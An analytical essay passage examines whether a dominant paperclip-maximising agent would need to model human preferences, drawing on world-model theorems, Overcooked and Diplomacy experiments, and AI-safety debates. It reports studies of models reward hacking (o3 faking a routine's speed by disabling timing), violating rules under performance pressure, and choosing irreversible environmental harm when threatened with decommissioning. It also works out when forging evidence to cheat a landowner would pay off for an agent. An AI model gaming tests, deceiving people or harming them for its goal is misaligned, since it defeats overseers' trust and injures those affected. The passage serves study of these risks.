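The estimate comes from giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a council has a 30% chance of approving each application for a new mill. The agent has to submit 20 applications, and its first action commits it to getting either at most k approvals or more than k. When k is 5, the chance of "at most 5" is 42%, so a good agent commits to "more than 5". When k is 6, the chance of "at most 6" is 61%, so it switches to "at most 6". An observer who sees the switch at 6 can infer that the council approves about 6 in 20 applications, without looking inside the agent or knowing anything about the council.

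If the probability is 30% and δ = 0.1, goals of up to 101 steps determine the probability to within 7 percentage points, and goals of up to 10,001 steps determine it to within 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.9 may have only a tenth of an ideal agent's chance of success. If it meets even that standard on goals of up to 10,001 steps, it must have the probability right to within about 2 points.

For a rare event with a probability of one in a million, however, an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of 101 steps could be wrong by about 150 times the probability. So the nearly dominant agent could have this sort of competence without knowing that it faced a one-in-a-million chance of being stopped, even with half a trillion clips at stake.

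A second theorem covers short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues construct one that behaves optimally whatever the transition probabilities are, so they can't be inferred from its behaviour. Such an agent doesn't need a world model. This result doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser, because it adds up the lifetimes of clips over the whole future.

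The researchers also tested a version of their method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The average error in the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem is about agents that see everything, but people's wishes are hidden. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below a half. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't choose at random, goals with just two alternatives are enough, with an error that shrinks like (log n)/n.

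His extension depends on goals about the true state of the world, which an agent might achieve without ever knowing it. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it could be optimal and still not know the underlying probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent also lost something by taking longer. The maximiser does lose by taking longer, because a clip made later exists for less time, so it isn't clear that the extension covers it.

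### One goal in a world with people

The theorem applies to an agent that will pursue many goals on request. If someone asked a paperclip maximiser to get at most six mills approved, it would do so only if that led to more clips. If its best plan were to build underground in a place nobody visits, it could follow that plan perfectly, and its choices would contain no information about the council. Richens and colleagues note that fully determining an agent's world model requires its behaviour under several goals.

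A maximiser would still have many subgoals. One that buys wire, applies for permits, hires workers and recovers from strikes must achieve different things as circumstances change, and the proof requires competence at only n simple goals out of the enormous number the agent could be given. If the maximiser is good at enough tasks that depend on the council, its policy must encode the council's approval rates. Whether it has to be good at those tasks depends on whether the council can affect its output, which can't be determined from a theorem about agents. The theorem adds to the earlier calculations by showing that nothing can substitute for this information. Even a large collection of clever reflexes wouldn't get the agent through long tasks unless the reflexes encoded the approval rates.

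The world model in the theorem is a table of transition probabilities, with no entry for what anybody wants. If the council approves 90% of quiet mills and 20% of noisy ones, an agent that has both figures can predict how the council ranks the two, so it models a preference. But if the councillors also disliked the mill's colour and never acted on this, the table would not change. The table would also be the same whether the council wanted quiet or, like Armstrong and Mindermann's council, wanted noise and always picked what it liked least.

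A competent agent in a world with people therefore has to model at most the effects people have, and their preferences only as far as these influence what people do. Models in general need only capture the properties that matter for their purpose, as Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*.

Richens and colleagues also caution that they have proved only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

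### Games against an opponent

In one important setting, an agent can do well without knowing anything about what the other side wants. Suppose the maximiser has to send a lorry of paperclips to a warehouse along either the coast road or the hill road, and a thief will be waiting on one of them. The table shows how many clips arrive in each case.

| | Thief on the coast road | Thief on the hill road |
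| --- | --- | --- |
| Lorry takes the coast road | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Lorry takes the hill road | 8,000 | 4,000 |

If the thief wants as few clips as possible to arrive, this is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. A minimax strategy makes the worst possible average result as good as it can be. Here, the agent should choose at random, taking the coast road with probability ⅓ and the hill road with probability ⅔. If the thief waits on the coast road, the average is ⅓ × 2,000 + ⅔ × 8,000 = 6,000. If he waits on the hill road, it is ⅓ × 10,000 + ⅔ × 4,000 = 6,000. The agent averages 6,000 clips whichever road the thief chooses, even if he doesn't care about clips.

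Knowledge of the thief can still help the agent. If he waits on the coast road 90% of the time because he likes the sea, an agent that knows this will always take the hill road and average 7,600 clips, 1,600 more than it would without knowing. But 6,000 is the most that any strategy can guarantee, and the agent can work out that figure from the table alone.

In two-player zero-sum games, a sound self-play method, in which a system learns by playing against itself, approaches a minimax strategy, which in a balanced game doesn't lose on average to any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain that this is why self-play has worked so well in games like chess, Go and poker. The best-known case is AlphaZero, which learned chess without records of human games. It played against itself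 to improve a single neural network that both suggested moves and judged positions, and it used the rules of the game to search ahead.

AlphaZero is good evidence for the claim that a capable agent can ignore human preferences. It plays extremely well against people without having learned anything about them. A human opponent who would rather play beautifully than win is just easier for it to beat.

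### Games with a partner

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, show how this changes when the players share a reward. In their competitive example, an agent assumes that its human opponent will play perfectly and picks a branch where it expects 3 points, but the person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In their cooperative example, the agent makes the same assumption about its human partner and picks a branch where it expects 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and they both get 1.

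If the agent in the cooperative example also had a safe move worth 4 points (a number added here), the risky branch would be better only if the person had more than a 3 in 7 chance of playing it correctly, so the agent would need to know something about the person to choose well.

They tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs make onion soup. The chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, earning a shared 20 points for each soup. The five kitchens were designed to make the chefs get in each other's way or depend on each other. Some agents learned by self-play, and others learned in small populations of AI agents. Another agent practised with a simple model of a human player. The researchers had recorded people playing together, about 16 games per kitchen, and trained this model to imitate half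 of the recordings. They used the other half to make a separate simulated human for testing the agents.

The agents trained only with other agents did extremely well with copies of themselves and much worse with the simulated human. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and stood waiting for soup from that pot while its partner filled the bottom one. In another, where the chefs had to move round a ring, these agents usually acted as if everyone would go the same way. They kept colliding with people until the people gave up and moved.

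The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent for all five kitchens. The agent that had practised with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Overall, its advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against population training). That analysis left out games in which people had mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

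The gap was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people worked out the agents' habits and adapted to them. An agent that doesn't understand people can still get some of the benefit of understanding them if they are willing to learn how it behaves.

The human model in this study was crude. It predicted a player's next move from the positions of the chefs, pots and onions, and did not represent what the player wanted. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a case in which wants matter, a kitchen with tomatoes as well as onions. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so training partners that all played for the highest score made only onion soup. If a person who dislikes onions chooses tomatoes instead, an agent trained with those partners spoils the soup. Even an agent that only maximised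 its score would have reason to learn about that dislike if a spoiled soup lost it points.

Carroll and colleagues considered whether practising with the human model helped only because it exposed the agent to more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, but allowed that enough variety might recover most of the lost performance without any data about people. Later work makes that look more plausible. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent, CoMeDi, that trained on several different ways of sharing the work. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people averaged a higher score with CoMeDi than the 3.25 they averaged with an expert human partner.

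*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) introduced CECP, which trains an agent in varied kitchens with varied partners that had learned by self-play. In its human study, 73 people played with CECP and five other methods, including CoMeDi, in random order. The paper reports that CECP coordinated better than existing methods with both people and imitations of human players. An agent could also learn about its partner while they play, which is the aim of *CooT* (2025).

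These results weaken the argument that an agent has to study people before it can work with them. If it has prepared for enough different partners, it may already know how to handle human habits. It still has to respond to whichever partner it gets, so it still needs to predict people. The kitchen task also allows only a limited number of ways to share the work. Bakhtin and colleagues cite language as the clearest example of a convention that self-play would almost certainly miss, since two agents inventing their own language would be very unlikely to arrive at English.

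### Seven players and no conversation

The board game Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. Players write their orders at the same time, and one player's units can support another's. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so to cooperate they have to guess each other's intentions from their moves. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn.

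Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version, France against Austria, it became superhuman. In the seven-player game, its success depended on the company:

| Players at the table | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Six DORA agents and one agent trained on human games | The agent trained on human games does extremely badly |
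| One DORA agent and six agents trained on human games | DORA underperforms |

DORA had learned to play in a way that worked well among copies of itself but didn't fit how people play. The 2022 paper argues that in games with cooperation, self-play alone doesn't guarantee good results with people, even with infinite computing power and memory, because many conventions may work and people use only a few of them.

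In that paper, Bakhtin and colleagues describe a successor called Diplodocus, which uses a model trained to imitate human games. For each player, it adjusts the expected reward u of a way of playing π by subtracting a penalty for departing from the human style τ:

u(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, and λ determines how heavily the difference counts. A player with a high λ sticks closely to human habits, while one with a low λ mostly tries to win. Diplodocus considers a range of values of λ when it predicts the other players, but uses a low value for its own moves. It therefore predicts human-like play from others without playing much like a human itself. A paperclip maximiser that represents and uses human habits but doesn't share them would probably behave similarly.

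Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one AI agent and six people, and all the players were anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. They ranked first and third by Elo rating, the system used for chess players.

The tournament shows how well an agent with a model of people can do against them, but the clearest evidence that DORA suffered from lacking such a model comes from games against AI agents trained on human play. The rules of Diplomacy also fix every player's goal, so DORA didn't need to learn that its rivals wanted supply centres, only how people go about getting them, including whom they tend to trust and when. A maximiser dealing with a real town would have to learn both what people want and how they pursue it.

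### When the agent could remove the other players

In all of these experiments, the rules limit how an agent can remove the other players. An *Overcooked* agent can't replace its partner with a copy of itself. A Diplomacy player can eliminate rivals, but only by beating them on the board with the same kinds of units they have. An agent that could get rid of people in some other way might find a model of them much less useful.

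One comparison from the 2019 study hints at this. Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with the same simulated human they would later test it with, so it knew its partner as well as it could. The pair still scored lower than two self-play agents working together, because the simulated human played imperfectly. If the rules had allowed the agent to replace its partner with a copy of itself, it could have made more soup that way than by understanding the partner. DORA's results are similar. When its copies held six of the seven seats, the lone agent trained on human games was the one that needed to learn the others' conventions.

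But the experimenters gave DORA those six seats. An agent outside a game would have to take comparable positions from people who might resist, and it might need to know a great deal about those people to succeed. How useful that knowledge would be depends on how likely their resistance is to work, and a game can't measure this if its rules give nobody a way to seize or defend a seat.

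## Separating knowing what people want from acting on it

An agent with an excellent model of people could still treat them terribly. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2006 about whether this is true of a superintelligent agent. In 2013 Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College, discussed the question with Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. Their example was an AI that people had asked to make them happy.

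### Loosemore's contradiction

Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) gives the fullest version of his argument. The Maverick Nanny is a superintelligent AI whose programmers told it to maximise human happiness. It decides the best way is to put everyone on a dopamine drip, and does so despite their protests. Loosemore thinks this story contradicts itself, because the AI has to be so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet believe that benevolence could mean doing something violent to people against their will. Bill Hibbard had made a similar objection to Yudkowsky in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learned to value smiling faces and then filled the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. Hibbard doubted that an AI clever enough to control the galaxy would fail to tell such a picture from a human face.

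His critics accuse him of assuming that a machine would share human values. He replies that he needs only logic:

1. The AI knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short.
2. The programmers tell it that the drip plan comes from such an error, because the plan conflicts with what they intended.
3. To go ahead anyway, the AI has to answer that it doesn't care.
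4. That answer treats its own conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
5. The doctrine contradicts what the AI knows about itself, so a coherent AI couldn't hold it.

Loosemore predicts that such an AI would notice the contradiction and redesign itself. He thinks people believe in the Nanny because they picture a machine that stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements and maximises a utility function. He prefers a design in which many small elements adjust to each other until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so that no single goal statement can make the whole system fail. He says nobody has built a machine of the first kind with human-level abilities, whereas the roughly seven billion people alive when he wrote were systems of the second kind.

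One might object that Loosemore has just redefined "superintelligence" to mean something too smart to behave like the Nanny. In an online discussion, he answered that the objection fails if there are substantive grounds for putting the two kinds of system in different categories. That is a fair answer, but his grounds are the contradiction, so it works only if the contradiction is real.

### Bensinger's reply

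Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand people well enough to predict their protests, and even to work out that its programmers would wish they had written different code. But he denied that this would change its plans. The usual summary of his reply is that the genie knows but doesn't care. The AI's understanding is in its world model, and the programmers wrote its utility function earlier, before they or the young AI understood human values well. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes Bensinger's remark that this "imperfect understanding remains the causal basis" of what the AI does, long after it has come to understand people fully.

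Bensinger argued that people can't avoid this problem by telling the AI to adopt the right goal once it is clever enough to work out what that is, because that instruction is also code they have to write beforehand. They would have to define the right goal well enough for the AI to recognise it, before there is a superintelligence to help them.

Loosemore and Bensinger disagree about step 2, which assumes that the programmers' protest shows the AI that it has made a mistake. Suppose a factory agent plans to send its lorries over an old bridge. An engineer warns that the bridge will collapse, and a woman who lives nearby says that the noise will keep her awake. An agent that knows it is fallible should take the engineer seriously, because he is disputing its estimate of how many clips will arrive. Unless the woman is likely to do something about the noise, the agent can believe her without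 changing that estimate, so her complaint doesn't show that it has made a mistake.

The Nanny is a harder case because its goal contains the word "happiness". Suppose a drip scores 100 if happiness means dopamine and 0 if it means a life that people would choose, while better hospitals score 50 either way. An AI whose goal is *whatever the programmers meant* might start 60% confident that they meant dopamine, which gives the drip an expected score of 60. If the programmers' protest lowers that confidence to 10%, the drip's expected score falls to 10 and the AI builds hospitals. Loosemore is right about such an AI. But if the goal is a formula for dopamine levels, the drip scores 100 before and after the protest.

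A paperclip maximiser's goal has the simple form. People who object to being turned into paperclips aren't disputing the number of paperclips. Loosemore's argument therefore doesn't apply to the maximiser unless its definition of "paperclip" refers to what its designers meant, as in Petersen's example.

Loosemore has a stronger point about what he calls checking code, which compares the AI's motivation with what the programmers say they intended. He reports that Yudkowsky liked the idea but warned that an AI whose goal was to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to consult the programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. Yudkowsky's warning applies if their approval is one more quantity to maximise, but if consulting them is a rule about what the AI may do, rewiring them first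 breaks the rule. A design with such a rule might be much safer than the Nanny, but it would no longer simply choose whatever scores highest on a single measure.

### Goals that nobody installs

Both sides of this argument discuss an AI whose programmers install its goal. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that a generally intelligent system could work that way. In her 2022 Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she objects that people imagine a machine that surpasses humans at every cognitive task but is still oddly mechanical, with no goals until someone inserts them. She argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports this picture. Human intelligence is closely tied to people's goals, sense of self and social surroundings, and she thinks an AI's goals would probably have to develop through some kind of upbringing.

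Her evidence, like Heylighen's, is a better guide to how a mind is likely to acquire goals than to which goals are possible. It counts against the idea that careless programmers would create a paperclip maximiser by typing in one line, but less against Yudkowsky's version, in which an odd goal that nobody chose emerges from training.

Mitchell also wrote that getting machines to grasp humanlike concepts was still AI's most important open problem. Language models have since made a great deal of progress on it. They learned these concepts from human culture, much as she might have expected, but before anyone gave them a goal beyond predicting text.

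### What language models changed

In pre-training, engineers train a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of human writing. They then train the resulting language model to be a useful assistant, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

Predicting text well takes a lot of information about what people want. Suppose a letter to a town council begins, "Since the mill started running at night, my children can't". A model that predicts "sleep" rather than "whistle" has captured something about noise, families and why people write to councils, and it has done so before anyone asks it to run a factory.

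Systems like this do not have to decide whether to build a model of human preferences. In the earlier factory example, an agent that was 99% sure people would tolerate its expansion did better by not spending resources on studying them. If engineers had built that agent from a language model, it would already know much of what it would have learned by studying them. It would only have to decide whether to keep that knowledge and what to do with it.

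An agent can learn from pre-training how townspeople generally feel about noise, but not how a particular council will vote on Thursday. It would still have to decide whether finding that out was worth the effort, though it would know much better what to ask.

### Did this undercut the old warnings?

Barnett claims that language models should have made MIRI's leading writers more optimistic. People often take him to mean that MIRI thought an AI would fail to understand human values, and he says repeatedly that he doesn't mean this. He separates three achievements:

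- An AI understands what people value.
- People have a function they can consult that tells them how good any outcome is.
- An AI cares about getting a high value from that function.

An AI that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, so its understanding doesn't guarantee a function that people can consult to judge outcomes. But GPT-4, the model Barnett had in mind, answered questions about good and bad outcomes sensibly and in plain words. He argued that it was on the way to providing a function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. Having such a function wouldn't make any AI care about it, but MIRI had said that obtaining one would itself be hard.

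Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Yudkowsky had earlier written a story in which a man wishes for his mother to get away from the centre of a burning building, and a genie hurls her out of it. The story's point is that the wish left out most of what the man wanted, and that describing everything he wanted would take a great deal of information.

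Barnett summarises Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger as replying that the difficulty was always in making an AI care. Soares recalls people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value. Reviewers of Barnett's post say that Yudkowsky has since added a note to the story saying it is about the complexity of human values and is not a parable about AI. Some of the reviewers find this hard to believe.

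Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised a commenter's line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder" than understanding an English sentence. If they expected language to come that late, it made sense to assume nobody would have a talking AI to consult while designing a safe one. Barnett seems right that they overestimated how hard this part of the problem would be.

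The function Barnett describes may still be unsafe to maximise. A planner given it as a utility function would search for the outcome that scored highest, including among outcomes that no person had ever judged. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in training with human feedback, where engineers use a learned model of people's preferences as the reward. The system in training often finds flaws in that model and earns high rewards for incoherent answers. GPT-4 might likewise judge ordinary outcomes very well but overrate the outcomes that a planner's search would select.

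A year later, Barnett restated his point. Around 2015, he says, people worried that an AI would take an instruction like "make as many paperclips as you can" too literally, with disastrous results, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. This makes it less likely that a careless order will produce a paperclip maximiser. But it is little evidence about whether training could produce one by another route, and an existing paperclip maximiser could use the same understanding of English to mislead people.

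### Whether early concepts become motives

MIRI's 2017 research agenda offered an analogy for knowing what was intended without caring about it. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraceptives.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the comparison with natural selection misses a difference in timing. His essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that modern training would give AIs a complicated mix of strange drives. Natural selection couldn't have made people want to spread their genes as such, because nobody had that concept until recently. Language models have concepts like helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early in their development. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand honesty without being motivated by it, but he thinks having the concept so early makes the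 system more likely to be motivated by it.

The mechanism is plausible because rewarding an answer strengthens whatever in the network produced it. Training can give an existing representation of helpfulness more influence over what the system does. Without one, training can only reinforce scattered habits that happened to look helpful. But human writing also contains concepts like "passing the test" and "pleasing the examiner", which fit the rewards at least as well.

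Carlsmith points out that models have generalised good behaviour fairly well to new situations, and complains that pessimists count every bad incident as evidence but ignore the many cases where nothing went wrong. Some models have deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, but he thinks they mostly did so for recognisably human reasons, such as completing a task. He concedes that researchers who look inside models may find humanlike concepts partly because those are the ones they can recognise, and he thinks it quite plausible that the underlying motives are very strange.

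He is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares mainly because he doesn't think safety requires an AI to share people's long-term goals. He would rely on it to refuse certain actions, such as seizing power, and thinks such refusals can tolerate some error, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use without agreeing with people about every picture. He admits that an AI with other long-term goals might look for the nearest plan that its refusals don't cover. A pure paperclip maximiser has no such refusals, so although the early-concepts argument gives reason to expect fewer maximisers, any that existed would be just as dangerous.

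### Would a little care be enough?

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the hope that training would leave an AI with slight concern for people, and that this would be enough. If an AI picked up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for "free people getting what they want", it might devote a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources to that preference. People might then live very well.

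Whether an agent with a faint preference would give people a small share depends on the form of its utility function. Suppose the agent has a trillion units of matter, each of which could become one paperclip, and gives people x units.

- If U = (10¹² − x) + 0.001x, each unit is worth 1 as a paperclip and 0.001 in people's hands. The agent gives people nothing.
- If U = (10¹² − x) + 1,000 ln x, the early units it gives to people are worth a lot, and their value falls until the thousandth is worth about as much as a clip. The agent gives people 1,000 units, a billionth of the total.

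So a small weight produces a small share only if the care has diminishing returns. (Neither agent is strictly a paperclip maximiser, since both give people some weight.)

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from its surroundings. They suspect that doing so is a human quirk, related to peer pressure and a tribal past, and they mostly expect such a preference to disappear once the AI began to modify itself. If it survived, other preferences would distort it. An AI that wanted to preserve people might still change some things about them, just as people who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children.

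They also think the preference could take many forms that people would hate. The AI might grant every wish within a small budget, so humanity would end the first time somebody wished for it. It could hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions.

The examples show how much can go wrong when a preference attaches to a vague phrase. They are less convincing for an AI whose preference refers to what people would want, because such an AI could use its knowledge of people to see that they would reject the nematode paradise. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI with the goal of doing what people mean is possible in principle, but they don't expect current methods to produce one. Carlsmith's argument suggests that training has a better chance of producing one than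 they think, though nobody has measured how much better.

A dominant agent that cared slightly about people, in the right way, would also need a model of their preferences for as long as they existed, even if it devoted only a billionth of its resources to them, whereas a dominant paperclip maximiser could discard its model.

### What models do under test

Some AI systems game their goals because they don't know what their designers wanted. One well-known system played the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* without general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant it to play. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts that system with newer ones that can describe what their users want and still do something else. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses "reward hacking" to mean getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test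 instead of doing the task.

Most of its examples come from o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. In one test, METR asked o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled part of the timing so that the routine seemed to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 10 times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

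On a different task, METR added instructions to solve the problem in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. It ran each version 20 times, and o3 planned to cheat in most runs whichever instruction it received. When METR described the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. METR knew of only one case of a human tester cheating in a comparable way, even though it paid people for high scores.

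In the routine-writing test, o3 could clearly model what the user wanted but did not act on it. This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that a system would abandon its plan if it could see that people reject it. A distributed neural network like o3 is also closer to the design Loosemore preferred than to the one he criticised. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploit *was* what the user intended, which looks more like a failure to model the preference. METR also asked its question after o3 had made the plan, so the answer shows that o3 had the information available but not that it considered it while planning. Cheating was also rare in most settings. It occurred in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, though METR may have missed some cases. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where o3 could see the whole scoring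 function.

Tests of workplace conduct found a similar gap. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 current models and 9 of their predecessors in 40 scenarios where breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule would help them hit a performance target. Some versions of a scenario demanded the result, while others only offered an incentive. Four language models judged the transcripts, and violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8% across models. Many models later judged their own conduct unethical. As with o3, this is mostly a failure to act on knowledge, although a later judgment doesn't prove that the model knew its conduct was unethical when it acted. The 0.0% rate shows that a model can stay within the rules under this kind of pressure.

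Two newer studies confirm that the behaviour is widespread but are less useful for separating knowledge from action. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) used eight settings, some unrelated to coding, and found that every frontier model it tested exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring, Grok 4 most often. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tested agents in gridworlds, simple environments in which the agent sees a reward but not the researchers' separate measure of safety. Optimising the reward reliably raised it but did not improve the hidden measure, and sometimes made it worse. This result does not show whether an agent failed to work out what the designers wanted, or knew and had no incentive to act on it.

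In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) looked for behaviour like the paperclip maximiser's in language models that hadn't been asked to maximise any one thing. The tasks called for moderation, such as harvesting a renewable resource sustainably, keeping a quantity near a target, or balancing several goals with diminishing returns. The settings were very simple, and the feedback explicitly showed the models that they had several objectives. The models often behaved sensibly for many steps and clearly understood the goals, then drifted into pushing one quantity ever higher. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that lost context doesn't fully explain this, because the failures consistently resembled the behaviour of a runaway optimiser. The models stopped following instructions they had understood, but the study doesn't test whether they understood people, since the tasks gave them nobody's wishes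 to predict beyond those instructions.

The most recent experiment, Northen and Wang's *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), did pressure models to optimise a single metric. In its scenarios, a model could meet a target by irreversibly damaging an ecosystem or choose an option that was good for both people and nature. The six levels of pressure ranged from a neutral description, through an instruction to treat one metric as the only objective, to a threat to decommission the model and an order to ignore side effects. Models generally choose the environmentally friendly option when a dilemma is presented without pressure. Under pressure, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the irreversible option in 64–77% of the relevant scenarios (14 to 17 out of 22). Its average across all six levels was 25%, so it must have chosen that option far less often at some of them.

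Northen and Wang then trained three copies of the model further on a small set of texts about outcomes that benefit people, nature and AI together. They also tried using a system prompt to tell each model to talk warmly about sustainability but base its decisions on the business figures.

| Model | Average rate of irreversible choices | With the "talk green" prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the extra training | 25.0% | 97.3% |
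| Most robust copy after it | 0.4% | 6.8% |

All four models got 42 out of 50 on a test of general knowledge, so the training changed what they chose without visibly changing what they knew. This looks a little like changing the town planner's utility function and leaving its world model alone, although a 50-question quiz is a crude check. The result also gives Carlsmith some support, since a modest amount of text was enough to turn concepts the model already had into fairly stable behaviour. However, the copy with the most training gave way most often of the three.

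It is less clear whose preferences the original model failed to act on. Someone had told it to treat one metric as all that mattered, and it did what that person asked at the expense of everyone else. The study is about ecosystems rather than human preferences in general, and a small laboratory ran it on models it had trained itself. Some of the results also depend on technical details. When Northen and Wang ran one of the trained copies at higher numerical precision, its failure rate under the greatest pressure fell from 18.2% to 4.5%.

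METR's question to o3 is very close to the checking code that Loosemore wanted. Engineers could build the question into such a check, so that a system describes its plan, answers whether the user would want it, and stops if the answer is "no". The knowledge this requires is now easy to obtain. METR warns against the obvious next step, which is to punish a model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because that also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect. The model would then have a use for a detailed understanding of what people notice, whether or not it cared what they wanted.

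## Testing whether cooperating with people yields more paperclips

An agent that knows what people want can use that knowledge to please, persuade or cheat them. Suppose the factory agent wants a riverside field that would let it make 50,000 more paperclips. The owner likes to swim there. She will sell for the price of 20,000 clips if the agent leaves her a path to the water, so an honest purchase gains the agent 30,000. If there is better swimming upstream, the agent could tell her so, and she might happily sell for less. The agent also knows that she is terrified of floods, so it could use a forged survey to frighten her into selling for the price of 5,000 clips, a gain of 45,000. But if somebody exposes the forgery, a court will take the field back and the agent will end up 60,000 clips worse off.

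If q is the chance of exposure, the forgery gains the agent an average of (1 − q) × 45,000 − q × 60,000 clips, which is more than 30,000 whenever q is below one in seven. The agent needs an accurate model of the owner's preferences for both the purchase and the forgery. Whether the owner keeps her path depends on how good the town is at catching forgers.

So the agent, which already has a reason to model her preferences, has a reason to satisfy them only if that produces more paperclips than any other use of the knowledge. Bostrom's warning that such an agent will turn on people as soon as doing so yields more paperclips applies here too. If the only person who can recognise a forged survey retired, that would be enough to make the agent turn.

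### Looking for an unkind plan that makes more

People who hear about the paperclip maximiser often try to think of an argument they could give it that sparing them would be good for paperclips. In Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way*, Yudkowsky tests such arguments by taking the proposed kind policy π₁, which makes some paperclips, and looking for an unkind policy π₂ that makes more. The agent will look for π₂ anyway, because it wants paperclips and isn't looking for a reason to be kind.

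One proposed reason for a maximiser to let people go on living is that their great variety of life experience might lead them to good suggestions. That policy would produce some paperclips, but the agent could instead take everyone's brain apart, store the information, and simulate a much wider variety of minds in a much wider variety of circumstances.

People shown a π₂ like this may be tempted to look for faults in it. Arbital compares this to an employee who asks for a raise, hears that the company might do better to buy computers, and immediately begins to doubt the value of computers. Yudkowsky suggests forgetting that there is a mind to persuade, imagining a time machine that emits whatever signals lead to the most paperclips, and asking which signals those would be. He also recommends studying evolutionary biology. Before the 1960s, biologists often argued that natural selection would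 lead animals to limit their own breeding to protect their environment. The conclusion was pleasant, but the way natural selection works gave them no reason to expect it.

The test is good at catching wishful thinking, but it doesn't prove that a better unkind policy exists. The article claims only that there will "generally" be one. It suggests, among other things, comparing the kind policy with the number of paperclips an agent could make by converting every galaxy within reach. For an agent that can do this, the comparison is nearly decisive, because a kind policy would have to be the best possible use of every atom it leaves to people. (An agent that suspects it is living in a simulation might calculate differently.) A weaker agent has to account for its chances of failure. If a plan has a 0.1% chance of making a billion clips, and failure means being scrapped, it yields a million clips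 on average, so a kind plan that reliably makes two million is better.

### The arithmetic of trade

The kind policy that people propose most often is trade. According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trading even if one of them is better at making everything. Suppose that in an hour, the agent and a person can each make either paperclips or coils of wire:

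| | Paperclips in an hour | Coils in an hour | Paperclips given up per coil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | ½ |

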